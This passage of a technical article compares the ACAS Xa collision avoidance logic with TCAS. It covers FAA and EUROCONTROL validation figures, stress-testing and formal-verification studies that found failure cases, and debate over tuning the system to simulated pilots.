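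| Measure | Encounters tested | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa 0.10.3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC probability, US airspace model | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
| NMAC probability, SAVAL model | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
| NMAC probability, vertical chases | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Corrective alerts at 500 ft separation | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
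| Crossings | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversals | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

(The published reduction in the first row is 19.57%, but the probabilities give 20%.)

In the vertical chases, both aircraft climb or both descend, and one does not follow an advisory, as at Überlingen. These encounters test whether the system reverses its advisory in time. ACAS Xa had its largest safety advantage in them. It also issued fewer reversals overall, which suggests that it reversed less often in ordinary traffic.

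The reductions in alerts and crossings had hardly changed since Run 9, but the reduction in reversals had shrunk from 65 or 68% to 46%, and the safety advantage over TCAS had shrunk from 59% to 20%. In Castle's 2014 figures, the risk was still 40 to 60% below that of TCAS, so most of the drop in the safety advantage appeared after Run 12.

This does not prove the logic became less safe, because the FAA may have changed the tests. If the new tests included more altimeter error, for example, both systems would have additional NMACs they could not easily prevent. Suppose TCAS has 10 NMACs and ACAS X has 4, a reduction of 60%. If altimeter errors add 20 to each total, TCAS has 30 and ACAS X has 24, and the reduction is only 20%. Later requirements may also have forced the designers to give up some safety for fewer alerts. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

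### European requirements

Europe first considered adjusting TCAS instead. Under SESAR, the European Union's air traffic research programme, researchers developed new alerting thresholds for TCAS. According to EUROCONTROL, these could reduce alerts by up to 40%. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2016) explains that the standards groups did not support further changes to TCAS, so the project turned to ACAS X.

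A logic tuned largely on US traffic might not suit Europe, where the main unwanted advisories come from aircraft levelling off 1,000 ft apart. The project wrote European requirements and tested successive development versions, up to the second-to-last. After its evaluations, it sent the FAA a list of areas for improvement, so European traffic had some influence on the logic before 2018. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11 A1 Contextual Note* adds that the evaluations used one model of altimeter error for high-altitude airspace with reduced vertical separation and another for the airspace below.

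The European criteria required ACAS Xa to reduce both NMAC risk and alerts by at least 5% compared with TCAS, with a hoped-for reduction of 25%. They also stated that when one aircraft levels off 1,000 ft from another that is already level, any advisory should preferably go to the aircraft that is changing altitude. A climb or descend advisory to the level aircraft would move it away from the altitude its controller assigned and possibly toward other traffic.

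When the SESAR project ended in 2016, its final report recommended completing the validation of ACAS Xa. It described pilot acceptance as an essential issue for later research to address.

### Change Proposal 1 and its validation

The standard began to change soon after publication. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality Change 1* corrected problems that emerged when manufacturers first implemented the standard. Comments during a public consultation led to more change proposals, which the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked EUROCAE to include.

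Change Proposal 1 (CP1) altered the threat resolution module, the part of ACAS Xa that chooses advisories, but not the surveillance and tracking module. The threat resolution module uses the cost tables and the online costs, so CP1 may have changed the offline costs, the tables or the online rules. The FAA's February 2020 approval standard already specified the version with CP1.

EUROCONTROL published its validation of this version in June 2022. Its radar data covered 12 million flight hours over nine countries, mostly from 2015 and 2016. It used 1,628 recorded encounters to compare advisories, and 200,000 generated encounters where the recordings were too few. To compare safety, it generated 9 million encounters and simulated them with different combinations of equipment, sensor noise and pilot response. The simulations took about three months on cloud computers.

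The study focused on finding measures on which ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS. EUROCONTROL compared this to looking for black swans, because a thorough search that finds none makes serious problems less likely but does not rule them out.

| Measure | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa with CP1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all encounters | 4.9% | 4.2% without ADS-B on the intruder; 3.7% with it |
| Risk ratio, both equipped but one pilot ignores advisories | 3.9% | 2.1% |
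| Risk ratio, both equipped, 5,000 to 13,500 ft | 0.36% | 0.46% without ADS-B; 0.40% with it |
| Recorded encounters with an advisory | 1,376 | 572 |
| Very close encounters without a corrective advisory, out of 86 | 2 | 13 |
| Vertical deviations above 300 ft, unequipped intruder | 71 | 99 |
| Advisories to aircraft levelling off at under 1,500 ft/min | 1 | 6 |

The overall European results were close to the American ones, although the two studies may not have tested exactly the same logic. EUROCONTROL estimated the reduction in risk at 16 to 24%, compared with 20% in the US airspace model. The number of encounters with an advisory fell by 58%, more than the 40% that new TCAS thresholds might have achieved. In recorded encounters where one aircraft levelled off 1,000 ft above or below another in level flight, ACAS Xa issued 86% fewer advisories.

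ACAS Xa also no longer had the one deficiency noted in Run 9's summary, a slightly higher number of strengthenings. In EUROCONTROL's generated encounters, ACAS Xa strengthened its advisories 73% less often than TCAS. Some of the drop since Run 9 may come from differences in the traffic and in how the studies defined a strengthening.

ACAS Xa's real safety advantage over TCAS may be smaller than 16 to 24%, because EUROCONTROL added altimeter errors only after each simulation. Judging by Stroeve's results, this method understates the risk more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS.

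### Where ACAS Xa did worse in Europe

The clearest safety problem appeared between 5,000 and 13,500 ft when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. EUROCONTROL traced it to vertical chases in which ACAS Xa issued a level-off that involved a crossing. This can happen when the ownship is climbing and an intruder below is climbing faster. If the ownship levels off, the intruder should climb past it, but if the intruder then slows its climb, the two may meet at the same altitude.

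The costs published in 2013 would favor such an advisory, since a crossing within 500 ft incurred no extra cost and a level-off required only a small change in vertical rate. EUROCONTROL does not attribute the problem to these costs, and later versions may have used different ones.

EUROCONTROL argued that other benefits outweighed this increase in risk. In this altitude band, the risk ratio rose by up to 0.1 percentage points when both pilots followed their advisories. When one pilot did not, the ratio fell by 1.8 points across the whole airspace. If the same improvement applied within the band, ACAS Xa would be safer overall as long as more than about 1 in 18 pilots failed to follow their advisories.

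This calculation applies an average for all altitudes to one altitude band, so the exact threshold is uncertain. But the US radar study cited by Londner and Moss found that pilots failed to comply with far more than 1 in 18 climb and descend advisories. With noncompliance that common, even a much smaller improvement would make up for the loss.

The 85% rate of corrective advisories in very close encounters also fell short of the 95% that Europe had classified as an absolute requirement. The RTCA and EUROCAE working groups accepted this as part of the trade-off for fewer alerts and lower collision risk. The criteria were meant to guide development and explicitly excluded approval for service, so EUROCONTROL used them only as guidance.

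The six advisories to slowly levelling aircraft are few for 12 million flight hours, but they affect pilots who are following ICAO guidance. It advises pilots who know of nearby traffic to slow their climb or descent to 1,500 ft/min or less in the last 1,000 ft before levelling off. Pilots who receive advisories anyway may have less reason to follow this advice.

Recorded and generated encounters sometimes gave opposite results. With unequipped intruders, vertical deviations above 300 ft rose by 39% in the recordings but fell by 31% in the generated encounters. EUROCONTROL gave more weight to the recordings because generating encounters can introduce distortions. Reversals against unequipped intruders rose in both, by 113% in the recordings and 37% in the generated encounters.

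EUROCONTROL's findings on advisories to level aircraft are inconsistent. According to its text, ACAS Xa issued more climb and descend advisories to the level aircraft in the generated encounters when another levelled off 1,000 ft away, but its summary table shows a 35% decrease. EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring these cases in service, which would be sensible whichever result is correct.

### Monitoring and present status

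EUROCONTROL asked for focused monitoring from the start of service in Europe. Simulations of the advisory logic covered billions of flight hours, but tests of the tracking module covered only tens of thousands, so rare tracking faults could have gone unnoticed. Careful validation had missed two recent faults in TCAS equipment, and each took more than a year to detect and correct.

Monitoring could also show how ACAS Xa and TCAS work together while airlines replace TCAS. EUROCONTROL's simulations suggested that encounters between equipped aircraft would produce more crossings than today for much of the transition. EUROCONTROL recommended studying whether to encourage small aircraft to carry ADS-B, which would improve ACAS Xa's performance without another change to its cost function. It also wanted the standards groups to examine whether changes to the logic could reduce the risk between 5,000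 and 13,500 ft.

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added ACAS X to the international standards, effective 3 November 2022. In September 2022, EASA had asked for a Revision A of the equipment standard as quickly as possible, according to RTCA's *SC147 WG75 2022 11 15 Minutes* (2023). It was to combine the original text with the accepted change proposals and corrections, so that planned European rules could refer to a single document. An undated FAA presentation lists DO-385 with Change 1 among the "previous" standards, which suggests that Revision A has replaced it.

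Although ACAS X had been approved, the US National Business Aviation Association reported in December 2024 that it was not mandatory and that products would reach the market over the next few years (NBAA (2024)). In October 2025, Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the mandated system.

It is unclear whether airlines had begun using ACAS Xa in regular service by then, or whether operational data has led to any change in its costs. The corrections with a documented origin came from manufacturers' first implementations and the public consultation.

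## Faults that the tuning metrics missed

A risk ratio weights each kind of encounter by how often it occurs, so a fault in a rare situation hardly changes it. The FAA's 2018 results for ACAS Xa show about 174 NMACs per million encounters in the US airspace model. A fault that caused one more NMAC per million would raise that total by only 0.6%. It would also have little effect on an automated search that scores each logic by such totals. Two groups working with the developers therefore looked for these faults directly. One searched simulations for the most likely ways to reach an NMAC, and the other compared the table's advisories with ones it could prove safe.

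### Searching for the likeliest failures

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues) tested a prototype that did well on average. In 1.5 million encounters between equipped aircraft, its risk ratio was 0.28%, compared with 0.80% for TCAS, and it alerted less often. Random simulation of such a system produces very few NMACs to study. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in an NMAC. Probability matters because an engineer can easily construct an NMAC by making one aircraft swerve into the other at the last moment, but engineers learn little from it if pilots never fly that way.

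The simulator uses random numbers to decide how pilots fly when they are not following an advisory. The search chooses the seeds, which are the starting values for the random number generator, and so controls what happens in each second. It then scores the encounter:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \log p_t + \begin{cases} R & \text{if it ends in an NMAC} \\ -d & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the events at time $t$, $R$ is a fixed reward, and $d$ is the smallest distance between the aircraft. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the more likely of two encounters that end in an NMAC scores higher. The penalty $d$ guides the search before it has found any NMAC, because encounters score higher when the aircraft pass closer together.

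The search builds a tree of possible seeds, second by second. It simulates many encounters to the end and runs more simulations on the branches that score well, while still trying some rarely visited ones. It doesn't require access to the internals of ACAS X, so the testers could use the FAA's own software, including the online costs and coordination.

Lee and colleagues tested Run 13 of ACAS Xa, which came right after the first run tuned for satellite positions, by searching for near mid-air collisions (NMACs). All aircraft had ACAS X, the sensors made no errors, and every pilot complied 5 seconds after a first advisory and 3 seconds after later ones. The search found an NMAC from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. The testers chose situations likely to lead to an NMAC and the search steered towards one, so these shares do not measure risk. An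 NMAC may still have been possible where the search found none.

In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft swapped altitudes before a pilot had responded. In one, ACAS X told the upper aircraft to climb, but that aircraft was already below the other one when its pilot began to climb. A later reversal could not prevent the NMAC.

Other failures involved tight turns, or pilots who manoeuvred against an advisory before complying. In some cases, two level aircraft were about to pass safely when one suddenly climbed or descended towards the other. Lee and colleagues consider such manoeuvres extremely unlikely. The simulator may produce them too often, because it leaves out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before an advisory.

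The most serious failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates advisories between pairs of aircraft, so one aircraft can receive "do not climb" from a second and "do not descend" from a third. Normally it then stays level while the others pass above and below it. In this failure, each aircraft received both messages, so all three got the same vertical rate and none gained separation. By the simulator's measure, this sequence was billions of times as likely as another three-aircraft failure, in which one aircraft had too little room between the other two.

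### Encounters that TCAS would have resolved

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but TCAS did not. They ran two simulators with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. They rewarded the search when an NMAC occurred with ACAS X and penalised it when one occurred with TCAS. This test used ACAS Xa version 0.10.3 (Run 15), the version in the FAA's 2018 results.

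Lee and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each of 2,700 starting situations. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in an NMAC with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and they came from only 10 starting situations. When the roles of the two systems were swapped, 39 paths from 22 starting situations ended in an NMAC with TCAS but not with ACAS X. Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that this result agrees with the safety advantage of ACAS X in ordinary simulations. The counts are weak evidence about the size of that advantage, since paths from the same starting situation may closely resemble each other.

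Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it alerted too late. In one, an aircraft was turning and climbing at more than 80 ft/s (4,800 ft/min) towards another in roughly level flight, and ACAS X alerted it to level off too late to prevent the NMAC. In the same encounter, TCAS prevented the NMAC by alerting both aircraft earlier.

In another encounter, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 ft/s. ACAS X told both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could do so. It then strengthened the advisories in their original senses, which brought the aircraft back together. TCAS issued no advisory in the same encounter, and the aircraft passed safely.

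TCAS had more trouble with reversals than ACAS X did. In one nearly head-on encounter, TCAS's reversals and the pilots' delays led the aircraft to cross in altitude three times, ending in an NMAC. ACAS X issued crossing advisories slightly earlier and kept them. Lee and colleagues suggest that ACAS X's better altitude tracking may have been a key reason, in which case the cost function would not fully explain the difference.

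### Proving when an advisory is safe

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examined the Run 13 table itself. For each advisory, it derived a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory cannot lead to an NMAC.

For a climb advisory, they start from the weakest response that still counts as compliance. The pilot accelerates upward at $a$ = 0.25 g until reaching the required vertical rate $v_f$, and then holds it. If the initial vertical rate is $v$, both rates measured relative to the intruder, the height gained after $t$ seconds is

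$$h(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{until the aircraft reaches } v_f \\[4pt] v_f t - \dfrac{(v_f - v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

Every other compliant path lies at or above this one, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is more than 100 ft below this path whenever the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min. If its pilot responds immediately, it is 100 ft above the other after about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe if the two take longer than that to come within 500 ft horizontally. If the pilot responds after a 3-second delay, the aircraft may accelerate up or down at as much as g/3 during the delay. In the worst case, it descends first and takes about 17 seconds in total to get 100 ft above the other.

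Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to confirm that the regions are safe under their assumptions. They assumed that the system has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical rate. They also assumed that the pilot follows the advisory indefinitely and that no later advisory is needed to correct it.

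They then checked the table's advice at 648.6 billion combinations of grid values. A combination counted as a counterexample if it was outside the safe region for the table's advisory but inside the safe region for another. With the 3-second delay, 2.3% were counterexamples. The other 97.7% include cases in which no advisory was provably safe. Each combination counts once, however rarely aircraft reach it, so 2.3% is not the share of encounters in which ACAS X gives bad advice.

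Most of the counterexamples came from the assumption that an advisory must be safe on its own. In a follow-up, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) also accepted an advisory if a later strengthening or reversal could still prevent an NMAC. For pilots who respond to the first advisory after 3 seconds and to the second one 2 seconds later, with the same limit of g/3 on free acceleration, this reduced the counterexamples from 15 billion to 278 million, or 0.04% of the combinations. The reduction fits a logic that starts with mild advisories and strengthens them if necessary.

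The number of counterexamples for the same table also ranged from 32 million to 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. These counterexamples are not necessarily dangerous, because the proofs show that the regions are safe but not that everything outside them is unsafe.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, later removed the assumption that the intruder never manoeuvres. They treat the encounter as a game in which each pilot decides independently, and prove that the ownship can always avoid an NMAC under certain conditions, including that the intruder's acceleration stays within limits the ownship can overcome. The proofs do not show whether ACAS X would advise the manoeuvre needed to avoid the NMAC.

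### A harmful "do not climb"

In one counterexample from 2015, an advisory creates a conflict. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 ft/min, and an intruder 1,200 ft above is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 180 ft/s. If both continue, they cross in altitude after 12 seconds. About 7 seconds later, when they come within 500 ft horizontally, they are 744 ft apart vertically.

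The table's advice was "do not climb". If the pilot responds immediately, the aircraft climbs another 155 ft before leveling off, while the intruder continues to descend. When the two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally, the intruder is 73 ft above, which is an NMAC.

Jeannin and colleagues found that inaccurate horizontal timing in the table was a major cause. They do not give the size or direction of the error, but a time that was too short would explain the advice. If the aircraft had met after 12 seconds, continuing to climb would have caused a collision, whereas levelling off would have left them 445 ft apart.

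### Cost, model or table resolution

The testers explained the late level-offs, the harmful "do not climb" advisory and the three-aircraft failure. The sources this table gives for the other faults are inferences from the published design.

| Fault | Probable source | Could a cost change repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Late level-off at high vertical rates | Cost of alerting | Partly, with more alerts |
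| Sudden climb or descent just before passing | Model of intruder motion | Partly, with more alerts |
| Altitudes swapped before the pilot responds | Models of pilot delay and aircraft motion | Partly, with more alerts |
| Tight turn shortens the time available | Model of time to conflict | Partly, with more alerts |
| Harmful "do not climb" | Model of time to conflict | No |
| No advisory although already close horizontally | Possibly the number of cycles | No |
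| Opposite messages to three aircraft | Coordination rules | No |
| Bad advice between grid points (possible, none reported) | Table resolution | No |

A lower alert cost would make the system intervene earlier in the first four cases, but also in many encounters that would have ended safely. For that reason, Lee and colleagues accept some of these failures. A higher cost on "do not climb" would not correct the timing error and would discourage the advisory in states where that advisory is the best choice.

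Another counterexample revealed the sixth fault. The ownship is level, and an intruder 1,000 ft above and 150 ft away horizontally is descending at 3,000 ft/min. Without a manoeuvre, an NMAC would occur in 18 seconds, but the table gave no advisory. When aircraft are this close horizontally, the optimisation covers only the number of seconds set by the cycles. Smith's standard value was 3, which would be too short to include this conflict.

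Table resolution can cause faults because ACAS X averages the costs stored at neighbouring grid points. Suppose a climb costs 0 at one point and 1 at the next, a descent costs 1 at the first and 0 at the second, and a level-off costs 0.4 at both. Halfway between them, a climb and a descent each cost 0.5, so the system chooses the level-off, which is not the best action at either point and may or may not be safe. Jeannin and colleagues checked only the grid points, so they could not have found such faults. A finer grid reduces the problem, but changing the costs would only move it elsewhere.

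The developers were improving the timing estimates in response to the harmful "do not climb" advisory, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on the three-aircraft problem. Jeannin and colleagues say that their discussions with the designers had already led to improvements, but do not list them. None of these studies gives the final corrections or reports a change to a published cost.

Jeannin and colleagues proposed three ways to prevent unsafe advice. The first was to impose a prohibitive cost, during the optimisation, on advisories outside their safe regions. The second was to add such a cost online, and the third was to check each advisory in flight and replace it if necessary. They were still discussing these options with the developers in 2015. With the stricter safe regions, a prohibitive cost would ban many mild first advisories that the system could have strengthened in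 time. This might bring back some of the disruptive alerts that earlier tuning had removed.

### Tuning to a simulated pilot

Stroeve warns that repeated tuning can build a simulation's assumptions about pilots, aircraft and sensors into the design. He considers this especially relevant to systems like ACAS X. Designers can also tune TCAS too closely to a simulation, but experts can read its rules and may notice the problem. The ACAS Xa standard defines 362 algorithms but omits the decision model and the cost function used to compute the tables, so an outside expert cannot check the costs from the standard alone.

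Stroeve concludes that validation needs models of everything that affects the outcome, including variation in how pilots respond, and that approval tests should use different models from those used in design. The usual simulations give all pilots a standard response or assume that one pilot never responds. His simulations also varied the delay and strength of the response. This variation typically added more to NMAC risk than any other factor, and its effect was much larger than the difference between TCAS and ACAS Xa.

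One encounter between two descending aircraft shows that a slow pilot response can be worse than none. ACAS Xa kept the aircraft 659 ft apart vertically with standard responses, and 450 ft apart when one pilot did not respond. When that pilot responded slowly, the result was a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The pilot had only just begun to level off when ACAS Xa reversed the advisory to a descent, and by then the other aircraft had started to climb.

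These simulations show which assumptions matter, but not how often NMACs would occur in service. All the encounters would have ended in an NMAC without a collision avoidance system, and Stroeve did not weight them by how common they are.

He found a different problem in ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which also gives horizontal guidance to keep aircraft well apart. When two aircraft converged at 45° at the same speed and the remote pilot of one followed this guidance strictly, they could end up in a livelock, where the pilot kept turning away and then back towards the planned course but the aircraft never passed each other. This happened partly because the simulated pilot tended to return to course. The finding does not apply to ACAS Xa, which gives no horizontal guidance.

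*A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (van Beek, 2021), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, compared the two systems in the same simulator. ACAS Xa generally had the lower NMAC probability but was more sensitive to worse conditions. Both systems were most sensitive to the chance that a pilot responds to the first advisory, the average response delay, and the size of altimeter errors. For ACAS Xa, doubling one of these settings roughly doubled the NMAC probability.

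ACAS Xa could be more sensitive than TCAS without being more dangerous. For example, if its NMAC probability rose from 1% to 2% while that of TCAS rose from 3% to 4%, the ACAS Xa probability would have doubled but would still be half that of TCAS. Worsening all the delay settings together produced a lower NMAC probability than worsening them separately, which remains unexplained. Stroeve co-supervised the thesis, so it is not fully independent support for his argument.

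The developers had begun to address parts of this problem long before Stroeve's paper. They allowed for uncertain pilot delays in the optimisation, flew Run 9 in 2013, and planned the further stress tests, varied pilot responses and pilot simulations that Holland and colleagues listed. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues describe their comparison of ACAS X with TCAS as one of the tools the FAA used to validate safety.

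Flight tests and pilot simulations include real crews, but far too few encounters to measure an NMAC rate of 174 per million. Large simulations can measure it, but only for the pilots and errors they model. EUROCONTROL's validation had some of the independence Stroeve asks for, but it handled altimeter errors in the same way as the FAA's 2018 validation, so it could not show whether the designers had tuned ACAS Xa too closely to that method.
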